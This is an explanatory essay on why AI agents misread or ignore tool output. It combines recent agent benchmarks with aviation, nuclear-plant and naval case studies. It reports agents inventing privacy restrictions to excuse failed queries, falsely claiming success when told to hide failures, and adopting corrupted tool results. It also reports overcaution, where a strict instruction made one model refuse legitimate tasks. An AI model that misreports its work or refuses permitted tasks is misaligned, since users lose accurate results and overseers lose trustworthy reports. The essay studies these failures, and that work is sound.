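Singh also found that a general instruction can lead an agent to give a false excuse. Under a neutral prompt, 1 of 396 responses blamed a privacy rule or other restriction that did not exist. After Singh added a sentence about prioritising privacy and data security, 15 of 380 did. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. An operator who reads such a reply would think the assistant was being cautious and might never learn that the database query had failed.

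Newer models still accept bad values from their tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), researchers corrupted the tool output that agents received. One search result, for example, gave "11" as the name of the German chancellor. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the corrupted search results in their final answers, including on some questions they could answer correctly without searching. The experiment did not compare different status flags.

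In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which the tool output clearly showed that a necessary step had failed, such as a test runner crashing. They then checked whether newer models claimed success anyway. With no special instructions about tool failure, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 34.0% of responses and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25.0%, so the 0.0% for signalled failures does not hold across all models and tasks.

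These false successes were concentrated in two kinds of task. When the user forced a choice between fixed answers, the false-success rate across the three larger models was 85.0%. Most of the rest came from tasks in which the user asked the model to conceal the failure. The rate was close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent, or mentioned the expected answer. Each kind of request came with its own tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. Still, an explicit error appears to prevent false successes under ordinary requests, but often doesn't when the user rules out "I don't know" as an answer. Many of these responses are probably misreports, since the tool output showed the failure.

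### Results that contradict each other

In the experiments above, the agent usually had one bad result. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested cases in which two pieces of evidence disagree. Sometimes a tool contradicts the user. For example, the user mentions a 2 pm meeting that the calendar lists at 3 pm. In other cases two tools contradict each other. One task was to prepare a briefing on an approved 2024 document, whose version was 2024 in the file's metadata but 2025 in the official registry. An agent that carries on has chosen one source without telling the user. The correct response is to point out the discrepancy and hold off on any action that depends on it.

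The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, so the agent should complete one and stop or ask a question in the other. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts, or always stops or asks, scores nothing. The 17 models averaged 28% on the 30 pairs about conflicting evidence, the lowest score of the eight categories, and 56% on pairs in which a necessary tool kept returning errors.

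Agents had little trouble with the consistent versions of the conflicting-evidence tasks, where their accuracy was 43 points higher than on the conflicting versions. The next table therefore includes only pairs in which the model completed the version it should have, and shows how often it also stopped when it should have.

| Model | A necessary tool kept failing | The evidence conflicted |
|---|---|---|
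| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.2% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.4% | 34.6% |

Each figure comes from a single run on at most about 30 pairs, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. But the gap between the columns is large for most models, and it fits the pattern Sethi and colleagues found. Models usually respond well when a tool call explicitly fails, but do much worse when every call succeeds and they have to compare the contents.

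One case comes close to a direct conflict between a success flag and the data. A health assistant had to match peaks in a user's heart rate with location and symptom logs. The location log placed the user at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which is impossible on foot. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that checked only whether the timestamps lined up. The check passed, and the model reported the evidence as verified. Other models suggested that the user was probably in transit. This is plausible, because a car can easily cover 7 km in ten minutes, but no tool had confirmed it. None of the models examined told the user about the discrepancy.

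Liu and colleagues also checked whether agents had received the warning sign before they went wrong, across three categories combined: conflicting evidence, failing tools, and risks that emerge during the task. In 74% of the failures, the sign had already appeared in a tool result and the agent went ahead anyway. The researchers call this mostly a failure of compliance rather than awareness. That may be too strong, because a model can receive text without detecting that it conflicts with something else. The finding does rule out the explanation that agents usually fail because they never retrieved the relevant information.

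The paired design also makes it possible to separate two reasons for carrying on. In signal detection theory, sensitivity measures how well a reader tells two states apart, and the criterion measures how much evidence the reader demands before naming one of them. Let *H* be the share of tasks that call for stopping in which the agent says it is stopping, and *F* the share of ordinary tasks in which it does so by mistake. Then

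*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A positive *c* means that the agent leans towards acting.

Across all eight categories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same sensitivity (1.78 and 1.73), so they distinguish good tasks from bad ones about equally well. GPT-5.5 had a higher criterion (0.47, compared with 0.01), which means it needs more evidence before it stops. Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a reluctance to stop can't explain all of the differences between models.

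Telling agents to be more careful can also make them perform worse. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check, among other things, that tool results did not contradict the request. Gemini 3 Flash, which had leaned heavily towards acting, went from handling 40.1% of pairs correctly to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59.1% to 51.2%, because it balked at 40.7% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 18.8%.

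### Honest about the failure, wrong about the cause

An error code can also misinform the user. In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, Shanto and Ramanan (2026) built an assistant that lets people request cryptographic proofs about analyses of clinical data. Each of its three servers handles a different kind of statistical test. If a user wrote "check my status" and the model didn't specify the kind of test, the status tool queried a default server. If the user's job was on another server, the default one returned a 404, the HTTP code for "not found".

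This happened in 267 exchanges with four open-weight models. In 252 of them, the model stopped after the one failed call and replied to the user. None of the 252 replies falsely claimed success, which agrees with the 0.0% that Sethi and colleagues found for signalled failures. But 102 falsely said that the job did not exist. Another 80 called the job ID invalid or said that it could not be found, and 70 mentioned only an unspecified problem. The 404 was correct for the server that sent it, just as the exit code of 0 in the piped test run was correct for `tail`, but the models that denied the job's existence applied the 404 to the whole system.

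Qwen 3 32B was the only model that tried again, which it did in 15 exchanges. In four of those, it presented an old stored status as current, although the live check had just failed and the tool had warned that stored values might be out of date.

The assistant's labels were another conflicting signal. Its software added "Backed by CoSMeTIC prover", a reference to the underlying proof system, to every reply that followed a tool call. All 252 replies carried this label even though the call had failed. The label meant that a tool had run, but a user could easily take it as confirmation of the answer.

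The result of zero in 252 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers ran each query five times at a temperature of 0. That setting makes a model's responses nearly repeatable, so many of the replies are close to duplicates. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

People also follow an automated message when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes it as using automated cues in place of actively seeking and weighing information. The study distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong automated message, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the automation did not report it.

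Mosier and colleagues tested pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. During one flight, the aircraft's alerting system gave a false engine fire warning. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, yet virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. When they later described their decisions, some "remembered" expected cues that had not been present. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who reported feeling accountable on their own were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

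Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They attributed the bias largely to people paying less attention to automated systems when other tasks compete for their attention.

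Agents resemble the pilots in one important respect, which is that both can accept a short automated verdict even though better evidence is available, as happened with the timestamp check in the health assistant's task. The pilots' false memories also loosely resemble the models' claim that the user was in transit, since both supply a detail that makes the verdict fit.

The two cases differ in other respects. The pilots acted on a false alarm, whereas an agent that accepts `status: ok` has missed a problem, which is closer to an error of omission. The pilots also had to check other instruments while flying the aircraft. The model in the balance test was given the whole result and no other task, so competing tasks can't explain its errors. A short addition to the prompt also removed nearly all of the model's dishonest answers, a much larger effect than instructions have had on people.

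The pilots' decision may also have been more reasonable than it sounds. Ignoring a real engine fire is far worse than shutting down a healthy engine, so a pilot could doubt the message and still act on it. Giving a customer a made-up bank balance has no comparable benefit.

### The exit-code test that is missing

None of these experiments directly compares an exit code with a summary line. Sethi and colleagues varied a status field in business data, and their signalled failures contained no competing value. Zhu and colleagues explicitly leave contradictory evidence out of their benchmark. The conflicts in *AgentAbstain* are mostly between two pieces of content. The cases in which `tail` or `ctest` returned a misleading 0 arose by accident and had no matching runs with a correct exit code.

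Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. Using one test suite, they could show agents all four combinations of exit code 0 or 1 with "12 passed" or "1 failed", then omit one signal in further runs to measure the effect of the other alone. They would record which signal the agent's next action followed and what the agent told the user in its final message. The order of the two lines should vary, because otherwise an apparent preference for exit codes could just be a preference for whichever line comes last. Each combination also needs a known true answer, because following the exit code is right in some cases and wrong in others.

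*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports the closest experiment, 160 runs in which a project's instruction file prescribed one coding style and the existing code used another. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80 runs and followed the file even more often. These percentages don't carry over to test results, because an instruction file has an authority that a summary line lacks. But they do show that an agent can describe a conflict accurately and still follow the outdated source, so an exit-code experiment should record actions as well as explanations.

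## Misreading caused by the layout and wording of the output

A confusing display can cause readers to misread a result, whatever they expect or hope to see. The U.S. Air Force studied such errors in the 1940s, when pilots often misread their instruments. Tool output is very different from a cockpit dial, but some of the same faults mislead agents.

### Pilots and the altimeter

*Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), a U.S. Air Force report by Paul Fitts and R. E. Jones, is based on 270 accounts of errors that pilots made, or watched someone else make, in reading aircraft instruments or interpreting signals. Fitts and Jones interviewed 100 pilots and gathered further accounts on printed forms.

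| Type of error | Accounts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several pointers, or a pointer and a numbered window | 48 | Reading the altimeter 1,000 feet too high |
| Reversing a direction | 47 | Steepening a turn while trying to level the wings |
| Misinterpreting a signal | 37 | Taking a colleague's reach for a control as the sign to raise the landing gear |
| Poor legibility | 37 | Misreading a dial with worn markings |
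| Confusing or failing to find an instrument | 36 | Reading the manifold pressure gauge as the engine speed |
| Trusting an instrument that had stopped working | 25 | Following a dead flight indicator |
| Misreading a scale | 15 | Taking the "8" on a compass, which stands for 80 degrees, as 8 |
| Bodily illusions, or forgetting to check | 25 | Taking off without looking at the fuel gauge |

These are errors that pilots remembered, so the counts don't show how often each type occurred. The specific error reported most often, in 36 accounts, was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The standard altimeter had three pointers on one dial, and the pilot had to combine their readings for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet. One pilot set the altimeter of a B-17 bomber to minus 200 feet when the airfield was at plus 800. The large pointer, the most visible part of the instrument,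 looked right because it points to the same mark at both heights.

A later U.S. Air Force report describes how Walter Grether, an Air Force psychologist, followed this up in 1949 by comparing nine altimeter designs. He gave printed pictures of the instruments to 97 pilots and 79 male college students, who wrote down the altitude. A plain row of digits gave the fastest and most accurate readings. The next best designs were a single pointer combined with a digital counter, and a moving tape.

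The choice of design mattered much more than flying experience, and pilots and students found the same designs hard. Across the nine designs, the correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.99 for speed and 0.93 for errors. With the three-pointer altimeter, pilots misjudged the value of a scale division in 5.6% of readings and students in 7.1%. Pilots were clearly better in some respects. For example, they forgot to include one of the pointers in 0.5% of readings, against 2.5% for students.

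Making the dials easier to see would have solved only part of the problem. Grether (1948), in *Design of Instrument Dials for Ease of Reading*, concluded that larger or better-lit dials would not prevent most serious errors, because the difficulty lay in interpreting what the pilot saw. The later Air Force report proposed that the chance of an error grows in proportion to the number of separate steps a reader must take. If each step goes wrong independently with probability *e*, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is

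1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *ne* when *e* is small.

With a 2% error rate per step, a one-step reading fails 2% of the time and a three-step reading about 6%.

Pilots also need to see at a glance whether a value is rising or falling, and a pointer shows this better than a row of digits. Designers therefore tried combining the two, but some combinations caused new errors. In the drum-pointer altimeter, a pointer showed hundreds of feet and a rotating drum in a small window showed thousands. Spady and Harris, in *How a Pilot Looks at Altitude*, cite a survey in which 137 of 169 airline pilots said they had misread this altimeter. They also cite a test in which pilots took 1.38 seconds to read it and made errors 2.4% of the time. Pilots read a version with a digital counter in 0.8 seconds.

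Spady and Harris then analysed where seven airline pilots looked during 108 simulated landing approaches. Only about 3% of looks at the altimeter seemed to be readings of the drum. Pilots usually know roughly how high they are, so they may not need to read the thousands each time. But they could miss a change in the most important digit because they had not looked at it.

### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

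A legible indicator can still mislead people about what it measures. On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They did not heed other signs of a leak, and the plant went on losing coolant for more than two hours. They also cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, because they feared the system was filling with water. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged.

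Besides the light, the Commission blamed the accident on poor training, inadequate procedures and regulators' neglect of earlier warnings. The control room also made the operators' mistake harder to correct. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point.

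Even during normal operation, the control room was full of signals that people had learned to ignore. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit. Operators also said that a maintenance tag had covered the indicator light of a valve in the emergency feedwater system.

### Ambiguity, salience, distance and silence

The cockpit and control-room errors share a few causes, each of which has a counterpart in tool output. One is *ambiguous reference*, in which a reader can't tell what a signal refers to. The relief-valve light showed the command sent to the valve, but the operators thought it showed the valve's actual position. In six of the Air Force's accounts, a pilot reading a dial for two engines mixed up which pointer belonged to which engine. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it mistakes the exit code of `tail` for that of pytest.

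*Poor salience* means that an important signal doesn't stand out. The drum window was small, and the useful alarms at Three Mile Island were hard to pick out among many others. In a test log, one line about a missing folder can appear among hundreds of routine messages. A language model has to give that line enough weight to change its next action, even though it doesn't scan the page by eye.

In other cases, the designer has separated related facts. The pilot had to read three pointers together, and the operators would have had to walk around the panel to compare some readings. An agent may have to combine a status flag with a line far below it, or open a second file to find the value it needs.

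A command that prints nothing can also be misread, because it may have succeeded or done nothing. Similarly, a needle that doesn't move may mean that the quantity is steady or that the instrument is broken. Fitts and Jones recommended research into ways of marking instruments that had stopped working, so that pilots could tell the two cases apart.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens formulated the *proximity compatibility principle* for arranging information on a display. If a task requires people to combine two pieces of information, the display should present them close together. This closeness can be physical, or it can come from a shared colour, a connecting line or a single shape that represents both values. If the task requires people to focus on one piece of information alone, the designer should keep it separate, because nearby items can distract them.

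In the piped test run, the agent needs to read the test summary together with the test program's exit code, but the exit code directly below the summary comes from `tail`. Because the two appear together, they seem related. Moving the code further away would weaken that impression, but the agent would still have to guess which program it came from. A label such as "exit code of tail" would remove the ambiguity in either position.

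These comparisons have limits. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the Air Force's classification to drivers and computer users and found that the categories for instrument-reading errors carried over less well than those for errors in using controls. An agent also receives text in sequence from its harness, without the glare, vibration or awkward viewing angles of a cockpit. Experiments on agents are needed to show which layouts mislead them.

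### The same value in two files

Harnesses often save a long tool result to a file and give the agent only a short preview or an index. This keeps the prompt shorter, but the agent then has to decide what to open. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) used PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water, to measure the effect on accuracy.

The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions, such as how acidic a solution would be after a reaction. They first wrote an input file and ran the simulation. In the inline condition, the harness pasted the simulator's report into the tool output, keeping only the beginning and end if the report exceeded 100,000 characters. In the index condition, the agent received a list of the report's sections with their line numbers and could open the lines it wanted.

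The agent could also have the simulator write chosen values to a second file, which showed more digits than the report. In one run, the pH was 2.751 in the report and 2.75065 in the second file. GPT-5.1 opened the second file, cut the number off at three decimals and chose 2.750. Rounding would have led it to the correct option, 2.751. The agent never opened the section of the report that contained 2.751, although the index listed it.

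The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations and check where each attempt went wrong. They asked whether the agent computed the right value, whether that value appeared in anything the agent read, and whether the agent then chose it. The first three result columns below cover the 137 questions with numeric answers, and accuracy covers all 158.

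| Model and delivery | Computed the value | Saw it, if computed | Chose it, if seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, inline | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2, index | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2, index and told to use the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1, inline | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1, index | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 55.5% |
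| GPT-5.1, index and told to use the report | 50.7% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the first three percentages gives the share of questions that an agent answered correctly after computing and seeing the value. For GPT-5.2, this is about 0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953 = 60% with the report inline and 0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824 = 47% with the index. Its other correct answers came from guessing or picking the nearest option. The index hardly changed what the agent computed, and most of the loss came later, when the agent chose a file and read a number from it.

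GPT-5.2 did not open the report in 60.3% of its index runs, compared with 53.0% for GPT-5.1 and 10.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some attempts produced a number that gave the right option if rounded but a wrong one if truncated. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 such cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, and Sonnet in 1 of 35. All three models saw the same layout, so it made the error possible but not inevitable.

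Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of how the report was delivered, separately from the agent's earlier actions. They stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions, then continued each run once with the report inline and once with the index. The agent could open files but could not run the simulator again. Over three repeats, it answered 71.2% correctly with the report inline and 61.8% with the index, a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). The loss was just as large for reports short enough to fit inline in full, so it did not depend on the report being too long to fit.

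Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. GPT-5.2 still chose the wrong option in 17 of 25 cases, typically writing that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750". The agents apparently treated what they were already doing as rounding. When the instruction named the report as the source to trust, they opened it almost every time and nearly always chose the right value once they saw it. The report already gave the number in the form the question required, so this result supports the idea that an extra step of interpretation caused many of the errors, as with Grether's altimeters.

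However, small errors mattered unusually much on these questions, because many of the answer options differed only in the last digit. Few users would care whether a pH is 2.750 or 2.751. Counting cut-off values as correct would have removed most of GPT-5.2's loss, but only about a fifth of GPT-5.1's. Some of the remaining errors were more serious. The agent's own file sometimes contained a different quantity from the one in the question, and the agent answered with that, much as the pilots read the pressure gauge as the engine speed.

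Final accuracy can also hide such errors. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 41.8% of index runs and chose the cut-off value in 15 of 31 relevant cases. Its overall accuracy barely changed, because it happened to compute the right value more often in the index condition, which offset the reading errors.

### When a command prints nothing

Some tools that run Python code return the message "Code executed successfully with no output" if the program prints nothing. The message means that Python reached the end of the program without an error, but an agent that expected a number may take it as a sign that the tool is broken.

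Suppose the agent writes code that adds up a month's orders for the online shop but leaves out the line that prints the total. Python computes the sum and discards it when the program ends, so the output is empty. If the agent blames the tool, it may switch to a different one or try to repair something that works. It only needs to add a `print` command and run the code again.

The agent in *Failure as a Process* that built a website in the wrong folder made the opposite mistake and took empty output for success. The empty output was ambiguous in both cases. Many Unix commands print nothing when they succeed, so an agent that has learned this convention will often be right to continue. But if a program was supposed to calculate something and printed nothing, the agent still doesn't have the result, even if the program ran without errors.

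The wording of the Python message makes the problem worse because "successfully" and "no output" suggest different conclusions. "Successfully" means that the code ran without an error, and "no output" means that it printed nothing. Neither shows whether the calculation was correct or whether the program saved a file. A message such as "The program ended without an error and printed nothing" is less likely to suggest that the user's task is complete, though the agent still has to work out whether the program should have printed something.

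### Solutions that agents see but do not use

Clear wording may not help if the agent doesn't act on what it reads. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by planting complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In two, the solution was a `solution.sh` file in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, it was an extra command listed in the help text.

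The three models tested were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. A solution counted as discovered if it appeared in the output of a command the agent ran. It counted as used if the agent then referred to it in a command, for instance to read or run the file.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solution discovered | Solution used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Varied work in a command-line terminal | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
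| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Everyday jobs such as managing email | More than 90% | At most 6.3% |

In AppWorld, the help text said that the command "returns the complete solution to this task". gpt-oss-120b received this text in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%. It solved 43.1% of the tasks with the solution available and 40.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the planted file more often, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

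A file name is weaker evidence than an explicit description. An agent that sees `solution.sh` in a list may reasonably assume that it is an empty template or unrelated to the task. That assumption is much less plausible in AppWorld. But an agent might also recognise the solution and decide that using it would be cheating, a decision many users would welcome. Researchers can't distinguish this decision from a failure to notice the solution just by counting the agent's commands, so they would also have to examine its reasoning.

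### Failures of attention

When an agent overlooks useful information, it may be able to understand the text but not use it when deciding what to do next. For example, an agent could correctly explain the AppWorld help text if asked about it, yet never consider the command while doing its task.

Engländer and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. On Terminal-Bench, they varied how much reasoning gpt-oss-120b did before it acted. Among runs in which the solution appeared, the model used it 17.7% of the time with low reasoning effort, 36.7% with medium and 45.7% with high. The file and its name were the same each time, so the layout alone can't explain the difference. More reasoning might also have helped the model understand the text, but the name `solution.sh` is already easy to understand.

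On SWE-Bench Verified, agents given a special file-editing tool in addition to the command line solved more tasks but were less likely to use a planted solution after discovering it. The researchers suggest that an agent with an editor goes straight to its usual way of working and pays less attention to its surroundings. This would also explain the low rates in AppWorld, where no normal workflow includes a command that gives away the answer.

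Training may strengthen such habits. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on more varied terminal tasks. The first solved 44.2% of AppWorld tasks on the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for the second, but it used the planted solution in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%. The difference in use of the planted solution is small, and the training tasks differed in kind as well as variety. Still, the result fits the idea that agents learn through practice which information they can usually skip.

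Researchers could test decoding directly by stopping an agent just after the help text appears and asking what each command does. If the agent describes the solution command correctly but ignores it in uninterrupted runs, it can decode the text and the failure has another cause. The question would draw the agent's attention to the command, however, so the answer would not show whether the agent would have noticed it without being asked.

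The distinction between misreading a report and never looking at it also applies to the chemistry questions. An agent that opens a file and turns 2.75065 into 2.750 has made a reading error. An agent that never opens the simulator's report has not misread it, so better labels on the report may do little to help, while a prominent pointer to the right file could help a great deal.

### The mark of a parsing error

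If an output presents passes and failures in the same way, an agent that misreads the layout should mistake failures for passes about as often as the reverse. A large imbalance suggests that something besides the layout contributes to the errors, such as the agent's expectations or a preference for the result that lets it stop working.

The chemistry questions come close to a pure case of misreading caused by layout and wording. None of the four options was more favorable to the agent than the others, and it could finish by choosing any of them. Opening the relevant lines of the report would have taken no more calls than opening the agent's own file. GPT-5.1 had no apparent incentive to choose 2.750 over 2.751.

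The way output is displayed often causes errors in one direction. An agent that attributes the exit code of `tail` to pytest will mistake failures for passes but never the reverse, even if it has no preference for either result. The same confusion with `grep` produces false alarms. Someone who examined only the runs with `tail` could easily conclude that the agent was biased towards good news.

Fitts and Jones found a similar imbalance in instruments with a pointer and a numbered window. When pilots misread them, the reading was nearly always too high. As the pointer neared the end of a turn, the window showed more of the next number than of the current one, so a hurried pilot read the next number. This explains the error without assuming that pilots wanted a high reading, and the same error occurred on both engine-speed and airspeed dials.

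Most of the reported errors in reading the three-pointer altimeter also made the aircraft seem higher than it was. That mistake is reassuring, since height keeps an aircraft clear of the ground, but it doesn't prove that pilots saw what they wanted to see. Pilots who wrongly thought they were too low would have climbed or levelled off, and might never have had a frightening experience to report, so we can't tell from the accounts how many of these harmless errors went unnoticed.

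A fair comparison has to change the result while keeping the display the same or reversing it. Researchers could show an agent a failed run with an easily missed summary below a 0 that wrongly suggests success, and a successful run with an equally easily missed summary below a 1 that wrongly suggests failure. The wording, length and order of the lines should match as closely as possible. If the agent misreads 12 of 100 failed runs and 11 of 100 successful ones, the layout is enough to explain the errors. If it misreads 30 of the failed runs and only 3 of the successful ones, it is treating the two results differently.

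## When the output contradicts what the agent expected

An agent usually has some idea of what a tool will return before calling it. It may have just written a fix, worked out a sum in its reasoning, or read the user's guess. When the output is clear but contradicts that expectation, the agent has to decide which to trust.

People tend to favour what they already think, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. In a 1998 review, Raymond Nickerson used the term for bias in both seeking and interpreting evidence, whether the favoured idea is a firm belief or only a working guess. An agent that has repaired the shop's discount code might test it only on orders where it expects the repair to work, and read every result correctly. That is a biased search, but not an expectation-driven reading. It would be an expectation-driven reading if the agent ran the whole test suite and dismissed the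 one failure.

In the best-known experiment, from 1960, Peter Wason studied how people look for evidence. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and they proposed further triples to discover it. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guessed "numbers rising by two" and tested 8, 10, 12 would hear "yes" and learn almost nothing, because the triple fits both rules. As Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues recount in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

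Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases that fit one's guess is not necessarily a bias. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", the triple 1, 3, 5 fits the guess but gets a "no", which refutes it. The strategy fails mainly when the guess is narrower than the true rule, and Wason's choice of 2, 4, 6 as the example made such a guess very likely.

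### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the U.S. Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger flight, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had heard that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the airport where the airliner took off. The official U.S. investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded.

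Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the recordings showed it climbing throughout. One operator also reported a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s, but the recordings showed only a code of the kind civilian aircraft use. The investigators thought the operator might have picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment was still set to that distance. After that report, some of the crew were convinced they were facing a fighter. The investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, and called the process "scenario fulfillment".

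That conclusion is an inference about what the crew was thinking, and the altitude reports have another possible explanation. Roberts and Dotterway pointed out in 1995 that the system had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a U.S. aircraft that was descending elsewhere. Some of the crew may have read out correct figures for the wrong aircraft, which would make the mistake a parsing error. Nobody can rerun the incident with a crew that expected an airliner, but researchers can change what an agent expects while keeping the output the same.

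### How much an expectation should count

Relying on a prior belief is often rational. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that its fix works, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that according to the project's notes, `test_discount` is unreliable. Suppose also that the test fails 20% of the time when the code is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong. One failure then multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21, which lowers them to 0.84 to 1, or 46%. The agent can reasonably keep an open mind about the fix, but it should not keep acting as if it were 80% confident.

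An agent makes a mistake if it dismisses a failure as noise because it believes the fix probably works, since the test was supposed to check that belief. The starting odds already include the agent's confidence, and the 20% already allows for the unreliable test. If the agent counts either of them again, it stays where it began, however often the test fails. After three independent failures, the odds that the fix works should be 4 × 0.21³ ≈ 0.04 to 1, but an agent that dismisses each failure separately would still be at 4 to 1. The error message also matters, because a wrong price points to the discount code much more strongly than a timeout would.

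A similar calculation applies when the agent has worked out an answer and a tool returns a different one. Let *a* be the probability that the agent's own answer is right and *t* the probability that the tool's is. If their errors are independent and exactly one of the two answers is right, the odds in favour of the tool are

*t*(1 − *a*) / [*a*(1 − *t*)].

When an agent that gets 90% of sums right disagrees with a calculator that is right 99.9% of the time, it should trust the calculator, because the odds are 111 to 1 in the calculator's favour. If the calculator is right only 85% of the time, the odds fall to 0.63 to 1, and the agent should keep its own answer. Even a sensible policy will occasionally lead the agent to abandon a correct answer because a normally reliable tool has failed. Whichever answer it picks, the agent can tell the user that the two disagreed.

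### Agents that give up a correct answer

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* measured how often agents accept a tool's output when it is wrong. The researchers gave 14 models three tools and corrupted their output. The first tool was web search, and the researchers had another model rewrite the results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. The second was a sub-agent, another language model that summarises documents for the first, and its summaries contained one false headline claim. The third ran code, and the researchers multiplied or divided each number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

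The adoption rate in the table is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer, counting only runs in which it appeared in a tool result. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
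| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents didn't accept every false result. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the false search results gave an unrelated value, such as a number where the question asked for a person, but it was 36.9% for invented names and implausible figures. In the code results, agents were more suspicious of a wrong number if its sign was reversed. If the sign was right, they adopted about half of the wrong numbers, even on problems they had solved unaided.

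Deferring to a search engine is sensible for facts that change quickly, since the model's own knowledge may be out of date. Outdated knowledge can't explain the whole result, though, because the override rate for search stayed above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading corrupted search results, several instead named Albert II, a monkey whose 1949 flight never reached orbit.

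For calculations, six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the code executor returned them, but 1.8% when a user supplied the same outputs in the prompt. For search results and summaries, the source made little difference. A model may well treat a code executor as more reliable than a person at arithmetic, which is usually correct. The researchers caution that the conditions also differed in whether the model had access to the tool.

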